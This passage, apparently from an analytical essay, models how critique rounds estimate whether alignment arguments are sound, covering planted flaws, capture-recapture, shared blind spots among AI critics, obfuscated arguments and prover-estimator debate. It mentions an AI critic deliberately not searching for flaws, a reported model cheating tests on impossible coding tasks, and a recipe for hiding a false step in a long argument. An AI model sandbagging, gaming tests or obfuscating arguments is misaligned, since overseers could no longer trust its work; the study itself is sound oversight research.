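This curve is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy, and nobody appears to have measured it for alignment arguments. Under it, each hour of critique raises the detection rate by less than the hour before. With λ at 0.1 per hour, critics need about 7 hours to reach a detection rate of 0.5, 23 hours to reach 0.9 and 46 hours to reach 0.99.

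An organiser can count hours or tokens but has to guess λ. Suppose 23 hours of critique find nothing and *f* is still 0.1. If λ is 0.1, *d* is 0.9, and an argument that started at 30% rises to 79%. If λ is 0.02, *d* is only 0.37, and the same argument rises to 38%.

λ depends partly on the critics' expertise. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that experienced software inspectors find more defects than inexperienced ones. Access to information also matters. For example, METR's questions about unpublished details led Anthropic to correct a claim. With AI critics, λ also depends on the prompt. A model that must describe a specific case in which the argument fails will probably find more flaws than one that only has to say whether the argument is convincing. Motive matters too, because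 a critic who likes the conclusion may stop looking early, and an AI system aiming to let a flawed argument survive could use up its whole budget without trying to find the flaws.

Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find, so a single λ can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all flawed arguments have an obvious flaw, with λ at 0.5 per hour, and half have a subtle one, with λ at 0.01. In the first hour, critics would refute about 20% of the flawed arguments. A curve fitted to that hour would predict a detection rate of about 0.9 after ten hours. The actual rate would be 0.54, because critics would have found nearly all the obvious flaws but few of the subtle ones. Another ten hours would raise it only to 0.59.

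### Critics who don't believe their own objections

Critics usually have to attack the argument they are assigned, whether or not they think it is wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models argue better for positions they hold. The questions had no agreed answer and were mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

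The researchers put 300 such questions to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and then again in different words, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. The models then debated each other on these questions, arguing both sides, with three turns each. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had given as their own, both in debate and when a single model argued to the judge without an opponent. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the model's stated position, it preferred the ones that argued against that position. It judged those arguments clearer and more relevant. They also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

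Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more work and lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt that findings about people apply to AI systems. The judge's own opinions are another possible explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, gave the same answer to a question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of who was debating. It probably agreed with the debaters from the start on many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A debater defending its own position would then win more often, even with worse arguments, because the judge already agreed. The researchers did not measure the judge's views beforehand, so their results can't rule this out.

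The two explanations have different consequences for assigned critics. If belief makes a critic more persuasive, critics will refute fewer of the flawed arguments whose conclusions they accept. If the effect comes from the judge's opinion instead, an argument for a popular claim about alignment will tend to survive whatever the critics believe. It would help to ask critics and judges for their views of the conclusion before the round and publish them with the verdicts. An argument's survival is stronger evidence when its critics thought the conclusion was false than when they agreed with it.

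Critics also should not know what the judge thinks. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's position, the models often chose to defend the other side, which they rarely did without a description. When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. If the author always replies last, this bias would lower both *d* and *f*, so scores from rounds with different speaking orders aren't comparable.

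Carro and colleagues call their way of measuring beliefs relatively weak. A model that gives the same answer every time may have learned only that the answer is acceptable. They also used a single AI judge and no human judges, so the size of these effects with human judges is unknown.

### The cost of too many critiques

More critiques raise *f* as well as *d*. The judge in the stopping-rule example wrongly accepts 5% of the critiques of a sound argument, so ten critiques would refute a sound argument about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The same problem arises when running several statistical tests. Briand and colleagues calculated that four tests with a 10% error rate would give them a 34% chance of at least one false rejection, so they lowered the rate for each test to 2.5%. To keep *f* near 10% with ten critiques, a judge could wrongly accept only 1% of the critiques of a sound argument,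 and a judge that strict would also reject more of the good critiques.

To see both effects together, suppose that each critique of a flawed argument succeeds 20% of the time and each critique of a sound one 5% of the time. With 1,000 arguments, of which 300 are sound, the results are:

| Critiques per argument | Sound arguments that survive | Flawed arguments that survive | Share of survivors that are sound | Share of refuted arguments that are sound |
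|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 560 | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 232 | 229 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 180 | 75 | 70% | 16% |
| 20 | 108 | 8 | 93% | 22% |

Surviving arguments become more trustworthy as the number of critiques rises, even though the judge makes more mistakes. A flawed argument can be rejected because of a good objection or a bad one. If bad objections succeed equally often against sound and flawed arguments, they remove the same share of each and don't change the mix. The change in the mix therefore depends only on how often a critic finds a real decisive flaw and the judge accepts it. If that probability is *g*, the factor (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*) simplifies to 1/(1 − *g*).

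After 20 critiques, people have discarded 192 of the 300 sound arguments. Someone who needs a single reliable argument and has a thousand to choose from might accept that loss. It is a much more serious problem if the aim is to find out how good an author is, or if only one argument for a safety measure exists.

A second judge who reviews each refutation can reduce how often sound arguments are wrongly refuted. If each judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad critiques and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both, and ten critiques refute a sound argument about 2.5% of the time. In practice, two judges will often fall for the same objection, so the improvement will be smaller. The table also assumes that each critique is an independent attempt. Ten critics who all make the same objection would increase both *d* and *f* by less than the table shows.

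### Planting known flaws

The most direct way to estimate *d* is to give the critics arguments with flaws the organiser already knows about. For the argument about short tasks, the organiser could start from a version that deals with the risk of a model picking up a long-range goal from human text, for example by filtering that text. Removing the filtering step while leaving the conclusion unchanged would plant a decisive flaw. Someone should then rewrite the whole argument so that no gap in the prose reveals the flaw. The critics shouldn't know which arguments contain planted flaws, or they may work harder on those.

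Suppose the organiser plants 20 flaws, one per argument, and the critics refute 14 of the arguments. The estimate of *d* is 0.7, but with so few arguments the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. With *p* at 0.3 and *f* at 0.1, the probability that a survivor is sound could be anywhere from 42% to 76%. The organiser also needs to check why the 14 failed. If the critics found the planted flaw in only 11 of them, they refuted the other three with different objections, which may have identified real flaws nobody knew about or been accepted by the judge by mistake.

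The idea comes from software testing. Briand and colleagues trace it to Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. If testers find 14 of 20 artificial defects and 7 real ones, they have presumably found 70% of the real ones too, so the program contains about 10. This works only if artificial and real defects are equally easy to find, and Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that the artificial ones are much easier. If this is also true of arguments, an organiser might measure a *d* of 0.9 on planted flaws when the critics find only half of the natural ones. A surviving argument would then seem to have a 79% chance of being sound when its actual chance is 44%.

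Organisers can also get flaws from existing collections. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. AI models made some of the errors without being asked to, which makes those errors more realistic than planted ones. Others come from experts who wrote flawed solutions, or from models that inserted errors on request.

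The researchers asked eight AI models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. They used another model to check whether each answer matched the expert's description of the error.

| What the critic had to examine | Best model named the expert's flaw | Human expert named the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions | 87% | not tested |
| Answers to medical questions | 80% | 34% |
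| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Solutions to difficult science questions | 69% | not tested |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most relevant to conceptual arguments, where bad reasoning counts as a failure even if the conclusion is true. Recchia and colleagues looked at common failures and concluded that models find flaws more easily when the final answer is wrong. If critics of alignment arguments are similar, they will miss more flaws in arguments whose conclusions they accept. The human score was also low, and the researchers note that the task may be partly ambiguous. Newer models would probably do better, so these percentages are not estimates of *d* for current critics.

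Critics can also tell that something is wrong without knowing what it is. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at separating correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. Such a suspicion is useless in a critique round because the judge needs a specific flaw to rule on. An organiser who uses the collection to test critics should therefore count only the flaws they name.

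None of these datasets contains alignment arguments, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in them may differ from those of a model trying to deceive. The collection is public, so newer critics may have been trained on it. Planted flaws can be used to estimate only *d*. To estimate *f*, the organiser needs arguments known to be sound, and nobody can be certain that a conceptual argument is sound.

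### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The other method uses only the flaws that critics find in the argument itself. To estimate how many animals live in an area, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If many of the animals in the second catch have marks, the population is small. Software engineers apply this method, called capture-recapture, to inspections by treating defects as the animals and each inspector as a day of trapping.

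Say one critic finds 12 valid flaws in an argument, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second critic found 6 of the first critic's 12, or half. If that critic finds half of all flaws, the 10 on the second list are half of the total, so the argument has about 20:

estimated total = (flaws on list 1 × flaws on list 2) ÷ flaws on both lists = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the critics found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain. If decisive flaws are as easy to find as the others, the critics would find a decisive flaw about 80% of the time. This gives a rough estimate of *d* without planting any flaws.

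This calculation allows one critic to be better than the other, but it assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When they aren't, both critics find the obvious ones, the overlap is large, and the estimate is too low. Suppose an argument has 10 obvious flaws that each critic finds 90% of the time and 20 subtle ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each critic finds 11 flaws and 8.3 are on both lists, so the estimated total is about 15. The critics have found about 14 and seem nearly finished, but about 16 flaws remain.

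Statisticians have developed versions of the method with different assumptions. Applied to critics and flaws, they are:

| Model | Flaws are equally easy to find | Critics are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mt | Yes | No |
| Mh | No | Yes |
| Mth | No | No |

Briand and colleagues compared six estimators for these models using data from NASA software professionals who had inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They tried every combination of two to six inspectors. The estimates tended to be too low, and no estimator was good enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best of the more stable estimators was typically 27% below the true number. An organiser using the method therefore needs at least four critics, and the example with two only shows how it works.

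The researchers recommend the jackknife estimator for the Mh model. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of different flaws found plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number found by only one critic, where *k* is the number of critics. If five critics find 16 different flaws, and 5 of those were each found by only one critic, the estimate is 16 + 5 × 4/5 = 20.

Other studies mostly support these conclusions. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had already found that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations recommend the same jackknife estimator but that people have little practical experience with it. Walia and Carver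 (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, note that earlier evaluations used documents with a known number of defects, and call for tests on naturally occurring ones. The method has since spread to crowdtesting, in which many outside testers report bugs. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses it to predict the total number of bugs in a program as the reports come in.

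With conceptual arguments, someone first has to decide which objections are the same. Two critics may describe one flaw so differently that it gets counted as two. If the organiser in the first example recognised only 4 of the 6 shared flaws, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 30. The NASA inspectors also described the same defect in different ways, so two people had to merge the inspectors' lists.

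Invalid objections also distort the estimate. In the NASA study, the researchers knew the real defects and could ignore false alarms. In a critique round, the judge has to decide which objections are valid. If each list in the first example contained two invalid objections that the other critic didn't raise, the calculation should have been 10 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 13 flaws. The critics would have found 12 of them and missed only about one.

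The critics also have to work independently and look for the same things. If one looks only for logical gaps and another only for false assumptions about training, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. If they share findings, or are versions of the same model that miss the same flaws, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

The result is also a count of flaws, most of which may be minor. The critics found no decisive flaws in an argument that survived, so the count doesn't directly show how many remain. The 80% estimate for *d* holds only if decisive flaws are as easy to find as minor ones, and they may well be harder to find. An author usually removes the obvious decisive flaws before submitting an argument but leaves minor ones in because they matter less.

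## Flaws that critics share or cannot locate

An organiser who suspects that critics have missed a flaw will probably add more critics. If each critic independently has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that five critics all miss it is about 3% (0.5⁵).

Now suppose that a fifth of all flaws are invisible to every critic, and that each critic finds the rest 62.5% of the time. Each critic still finds half of all flaws on average (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), so testing the critics one at a time would give the same result as before. But the group now misses about 21%:

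share missed by all five = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵ ≈ 0.21

| Number of critics | Flaws all of them miss, if independent | Flaws all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

An organiser who assumed that five critics miss flaws independently would put their combined detection rate at 0.97, when it is 0.79. With *p* at 0.3 and *f* at 0.1, the survival formula would give a surviving argument a 93% chance of being sound instead of 65%. Capture-recapture wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it estimates only how many flaws these critics could have found.

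If five copies of a model all assumed that training removes any goal it doesn't reward, they would all overlook the gap in the argument about short tasks, and so would a sixth copy.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, think shared errors could undermine automated alignment research as a whole. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents research the safety of their successors. The agents' work goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys that generation, which then helps assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging anything, but argue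 that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

Much alignment work involves tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what an honesty test's results imply about a more capable model. Agents trained on human feedback learn to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people don't notice. Agents will also make some errors unlike those humans make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer may not think to check for this because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and may one day use arguments that people can't follow.

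Even if each piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, people can make mistakes when they combine the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

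Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the weights and training data that agents share, the biases that human reviewers share, and the methods and concepts that the whole field shares. All three could affect a critique round at once. A judge with the same blind spot as the critics would reject the objection of the one outsider who saw the flaw.

In most sciences, later results expose mistakes that everyone made. Physicists generally believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and then relativity led them to give it up. In alignment, the result that exposes the mistake might be the deployment of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues mention adversarial review as one way to improve human judgement but expect it to be insufficient.

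The case made by Bowkis and colleagues is itself a conceptual argument. They cite errors in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but people caught those errors, so we can't tell from them how many go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues propose a direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

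One reader objected in an online discussion of the paper that people will know AI-generated research contains many mistakes and will trust it less. Millions of AI-written papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort, with less danger of overconfidence. This seems right for unreviewed work. But people are supposed to use a survival score to decide which arguments to trust more, so if the critics share a blind spot, the score could remove the caution this reader relies on.

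Another reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought the paper made too much of the work sound uncheckable. Engineers can measure whether a test covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved well in them. The reader conceded that these measurements don't help with correlated evidence. A third reader worried about errors in how a whole field frames its question. Before 2008, analysts priced credit products using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model looked sound on its own, and further checks within the same framework would probably not have exposed the problem.

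### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among the 71 models on Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

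Choosing models from different companies helped only modestly. In the researchers' regression, coming from the same company was associated with agreement only 2 percentage points higher on Helm and 7 points higher on HuggingFace. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. If an organiser replaces weak critics with the best available ones, each critic may therefore find more flaws, but the flaws they still miss may overlap more.

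Later studies with newer models had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A critique round needs only one critic to find the flaw, provided the judge recognises it. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This is little reassurance, because 15 models guessing independently among four options would do about as well (1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 98.7%), and a lucky guess doesn't come with an explanation that a judge could check.

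Confidence doesn't seem to be a good way to spot shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and most of the wrong answers that GPT and Claude models shared were confident ones. In one comparison, both models were wrong on only 12 questions, and their rate of picking the same wrong answer was not statistically significant.

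Critics can also make the same errors without having had the same training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement rates depend on how attractive each wrong option is. If a wrong option is tempting enough, a person or a model with entirely different training may also pick it.

All these figures are about answers, and critiques could overlap more or less than answers. Two models that believe the same wrong answer will probably both approve of a bad argument for it, though a critic told to attack it might find the flaw anyway. Cox's models raised different objections to the same alignment proposal, but that experiment was small.

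None of these studies measured whether adding human critics reduces the overlap. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses on creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do, which is a reason to expect people to contribute different objections. In the five-critic example, more AI critics could not bring the share of missed flaws below 20%, however many were added. One person who found 20% of the flaws of either kind would reduce it from 21% to 16%.

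This assumes that people are as good at finding the flaws AI critics miss as they are at finding other flaws. They may be worse if training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that people overlook, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. An organiser could check by planting flaws and recording which ones the human critics found but all the AI critics missed.

### When everyone knows there is a flaw

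Critics may also know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people on physics questions. They found ways to deal with most of the tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers therefore let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, so the team had to agree on a meaning early. But they had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, in which the conclusion is wrong but neither side can locate the flaw.

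Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it has factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater says it has none, arguing that there is no factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these two claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would need to know something about the factors, and finding them would take an impractical amount of computation.

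Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a careful judge, since the honest debater could explain why the factors are so hard to find. But they also give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose F is false, and the author picks some claim A that has a 50% chance of being true. The author then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

These imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is false, it's the first. If A is true, it's the second, since F is false. (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) The author can then defend each statement in the same way. To defend A, the author picks a new claim B with a 50% chance of being true and argues:

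1. If B is true, then A is true.
2. If the previous statement is true, then A is true.

After ten rounds of splitting every statement in two, the author has 1,024 statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A critic who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. Five critics who each check a different 20 have a 10% chance, and to reach 90% they would have to check about 920 statements between them.

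For ordinary questions, the author picks subclaims that an honest person might make and that are about 50% likely to be true if the author's answer is wrong. After enough steps, the author is either defending a true claim or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, sound argument. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments were long too, some with about 30 statements when less than half of the argument was written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side. A judge who trusts long arguments lets obfuscated ones survive, which lowers *d*, while a judge who distrusts them rejects more sound ones, which raises *f*.

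It is unclear how common the problem would be in critique rounds. Barnes and Christiano studied arguments about physics, and a comment under their post says they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Critics in a critique round have the advantage of a fixed text that they can read in full. But a short text can contain a step that would take many pages to justify, such as the claim that training removes goals it never rewards.

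An AI author that writes fifty drafts and submits the one most likely to survive critique will tend to pick one whose flaws are hard to locate, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve this by giving the critic an easier job. In the older form of debate, the critic had to pick out the false step. In theirs, the critic (the "estimator") only says how likely each step is to be true, and the author (the "prover") has to show that an estimate is wrong. A debate runs like this:

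1. The author claims that the answer to a question is yes or no, and the critic gives the probability that it is yes. The author gets a small reward if this estimate favours the author's answer.
2. The author says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
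4. The rules compare the critic's old estimate with what the new probabilities imply. If the author predicted the direction of the error correctly, the author gains in proportion to its size and the critic loses the same amount. If the author got the direction wrong, the critic gains instead.
5. The author picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with larger rewards.
6. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for a human to judge, and the rules compare the critic's estimate with the human's verdict.

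Suppose a dishonest author offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The critic says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with rejecting the conclusion. If the author picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, the author gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero, so the critic has defended a correct view without finding the flaw.

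Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the author's average reward. Let *n* be the number of levels of subclaims, and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims:

reward of an honest author with a suitable argument ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^(*n* + 1)

reward of any author ≤ P(the author's answer is correct) ÷ ρ^(*n* + 1) + a small error

The first bound holds for any critic, and the second holds for a suitable critic that uses somewhat more computation than the author. An author that is right only half the time can therefore get only about half the reward of an honest one, so training both sides to win should produce an author that nearly always answers correctly.

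The proof shows that a suitable critic exists but doesn't provide a practical way to build one, because the construction uses the correct answers. The bound on the critic's computation also grows quickly with *q*, the number of subclaims per step. It includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The main restriction is *stability*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, and no two fail together, the conclusion is wrong half the time, so ρ is 10. With three levels, useful training takes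 on the order of 4³ = 64 debates for the drug example and 10³ = 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

Stability was difficult to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined it in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three authors listed on the July 2026 revision, found the error and fixed it in that version.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are the only ones an author has for a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. One objection in discussions of the protocol was that a judge could get the same safety by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that accepting the sound ones is the harder problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, describes the earlier result as limited to problems with sufficiently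 stable decompositions.

### What a conceptual argument may lack

Many alignment arguments fail if any one of their claims is false. If a model acquires goals that its training doesn't reward, the argument about short tasks fails, even if its other claims are solid. An author could make the argument more robust by adding independent reasons for the conclusion. But then someone has to judge whether the reasons are independent, which is also the difficulty with the ten papers.

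The proof also assumes that an honest author knows the answer to every subclaim, and that the debate ends in claims a human can judge correctly. For a conceptual argument, the last claim might be that a capable model is unlikely to pick up a long-range goal from human text. Experts could disagree about that. If human judges are biased in a predictable way, the author can also choose subclaims that exploit the bias. The critic must also be roughly as capable as the author, so the guarantee doesn't cover a weaker critic facing a much stronger author.

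Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a test of their protocol with language models. Kenton and colleagues used a different game in their mathematics debates, telling the critic to find the single error that changes the final answer or to confirm that the solution is correct. With an obfuscated argument, a critic who knows the answer is wrong could do neither.

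### Penalties for unclear arguments

Marking down arguments that are hard to follow would help against obfuscation that relies on ambiguity, and an organiser could adapt the clarity rating that Cooper and colleagues give critiques to do this. A clarity penalty wouldn't affect the logic example, because every statement in it has a precise meaning.

A penalty for length or complexity would catch that example but would also penalize many sound arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to give a layperson a short argument for it, because their confidence comes partly from experience. A length penalty would also encourage authors to compress ten doubtful steps into one sentence, which makes the flaw harder to find.

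Borrowing from prover-estimator debate might work better. Critics could give a probability for each claim on the list, and the author would have to support the ones with low estimates. For the argument about short tasks, a critic might give the first two claims 90% each and the third 40%. The author would then have to produce evidence for the third claim, that models acquire only the goals their training rewards, even if the critic couldn't describe a case in which they don't. Nobody seems to have tried this. But critics could give every claim a low probability without penalty, since a conceptual argument has no final verdict that would prove them wrong.

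## Unequal critique effort in comparisons of AI-assisted and human work

A developer deciding how much alignment research to hand over to AI systems may want to know whether AI-assisted arguments are as sound as arguments people write without AI. They could have critics look for flaws in both and compare how many hold up, but the comparison is fair only if critics are equally likely to catch a flaw in either kind.

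Say 40% of the arguments in each group are sound, the judge never refutes a sound one (*f* = 0), and critics find decisive flaws at a rate λ of 0.3 per hour. Each human argument gets five hours of attack. The AI-assisted arguments arrive in much larger numbers, so each gets one hour. If the detection rate follows the exponential effort curve, then

survival rate = share sound + share flawed × exp(−λ × hours)

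This gives survival rates of 0.4 + 0.6 × exp(−1.5), or 53%, for the human group and 0.4 + 0.6 × exp(−0.3), or 84%, for the AI-assisted group. The two groups are equally good, so the 31-point gap comes entirely from unequal critique effort. Even if every AI-assisted argument were flawed, 74% would survive one hour of critique, which is still higher than the human group's 53%.

Spending five hours critiquing each argument in both groups may not make the comparison fair. If flaws in AI-assisted work are half as easy to find, λ is 0.15 for that group, and the group still scores higher, 68% to 53%. Critics would need ten hours per AI-assisted argument to close the gap.

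| Group | λ | Hours | *d* | Survival rate | Share of survivors that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.3 | 5 | 0.78 | 53% | 75% |
| AI-assisted | 0.3 | 1 | 0.26 | 84% | 47% |
| AI-assisted | 0.15 | 5 | 0.53 | 68% | 59% |
| AI-assisted | 0.15 | 10 | 0.78 | 53% | 75% |

Someone who relied on the survivors from the group with the higher survival rate would be relying on the less trustworthy ones.

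### What makes the attack unequal

Some causes of unequal scrutiny favour AI-assisted work and others count against it:

| Cause | Likely effect on AI-assisted work | Its survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| More arguments than reviewers have time for | *d* falls | rises |
| Cheap AI critics, used mainly on AI-assisted work | *d* and *f* rise | falls |
| Suspicion of AI text | *f* rises, and perhaps *d* | falls |
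| Fluent prose | *d* falls | rises |
| Greater length, with the same hours | *d* falls | rises |
| More replies from the author | *d* and *f* fall | rises |
| AI critics reading their own model's text | *d* falls | rises |
| Practice against the scoring critics | *d* falls | rises |

Most of the available measurements come from peer review of machine-learning papers, and none come from alignment arguments.

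Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that submissions to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. But no one seems to have measured whether reviewers spend less time on AI-assisted papers. Human reviewers can miss a great deal anyway. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. At that rate, four independent reviews would together have about a 5% chance of catching it.

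An hour of critique can also cover different amounts of work, depending on whether the reviewer uses a language model. In a survey after ICML 2026, reviewers who had used language models generally said that this saved them time. The conference had randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited help. Acceptance rates under the two policies differed by only half a percentage point. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, so the experiment is better evidence about the two policies than about reviewing with and without AI. Similar acceptance rates also don't show whether reviewers caught the same flaws.

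AI critics cost so little that an organiser could use them on every AI-assisted argument and save the human critics for human work. The difference in survival between the two groups would then partly reflect the difference between critics. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers for the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Of the committee members who responded to a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had trouble catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Respondents also rated the AI reviews as more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors, both of which could raise *f*.

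A single sentence in the prompt can change the result. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two AI models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. If 40% of a group were sound and *f* were 0, these detection rates would give survival rates of 93% and 87%. Two organisers using the same critics with different prompts could report results six percentage points apart. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, and current ones would probably find more errors.

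### Suspicion and fluency

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) measured suspicion by changing only the section where authors declare how they used AI. It used 150 submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference, each with up to nine different declarations, and six AI models rated the versions from 0 to 10.

Declaring AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings. When the declaration said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step, three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings. All six did so when the declaration said AI had done everything. This last penalty ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review before rating. The papers were identical, so a penalty like this would lower the scores of sound arguments too.

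A small penalty can still change many verdicts. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, then added a declaration of agentic work to one accepted paper at a time. One model, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating. When the researchers used its most likely rating, the declaration raised the rejection rate among its accepted papers to 13 percentage points above that of a repeat review. When they used its probability-weighted average rating, the difference was 77 points, because many accepted papers were just above the cut-off and nearly all of them dropped slightly. A judge who refutes any argument with a credence below 0.5 could be just as sensitive if many arguments score slightly above 0.5.

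The evidence about people is less direct. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a declaration by itself changes a human reviewer's rating. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), telling people that AI had written a scientific abstract had at most marginal effects on how they edited it. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used word frequencies to detect AI text in papers and reviews from three conferences. Among the weakest papers, human reviewers rated the AI-assisted ones about a point lower than the others, but there was no difference among the strongest papers.

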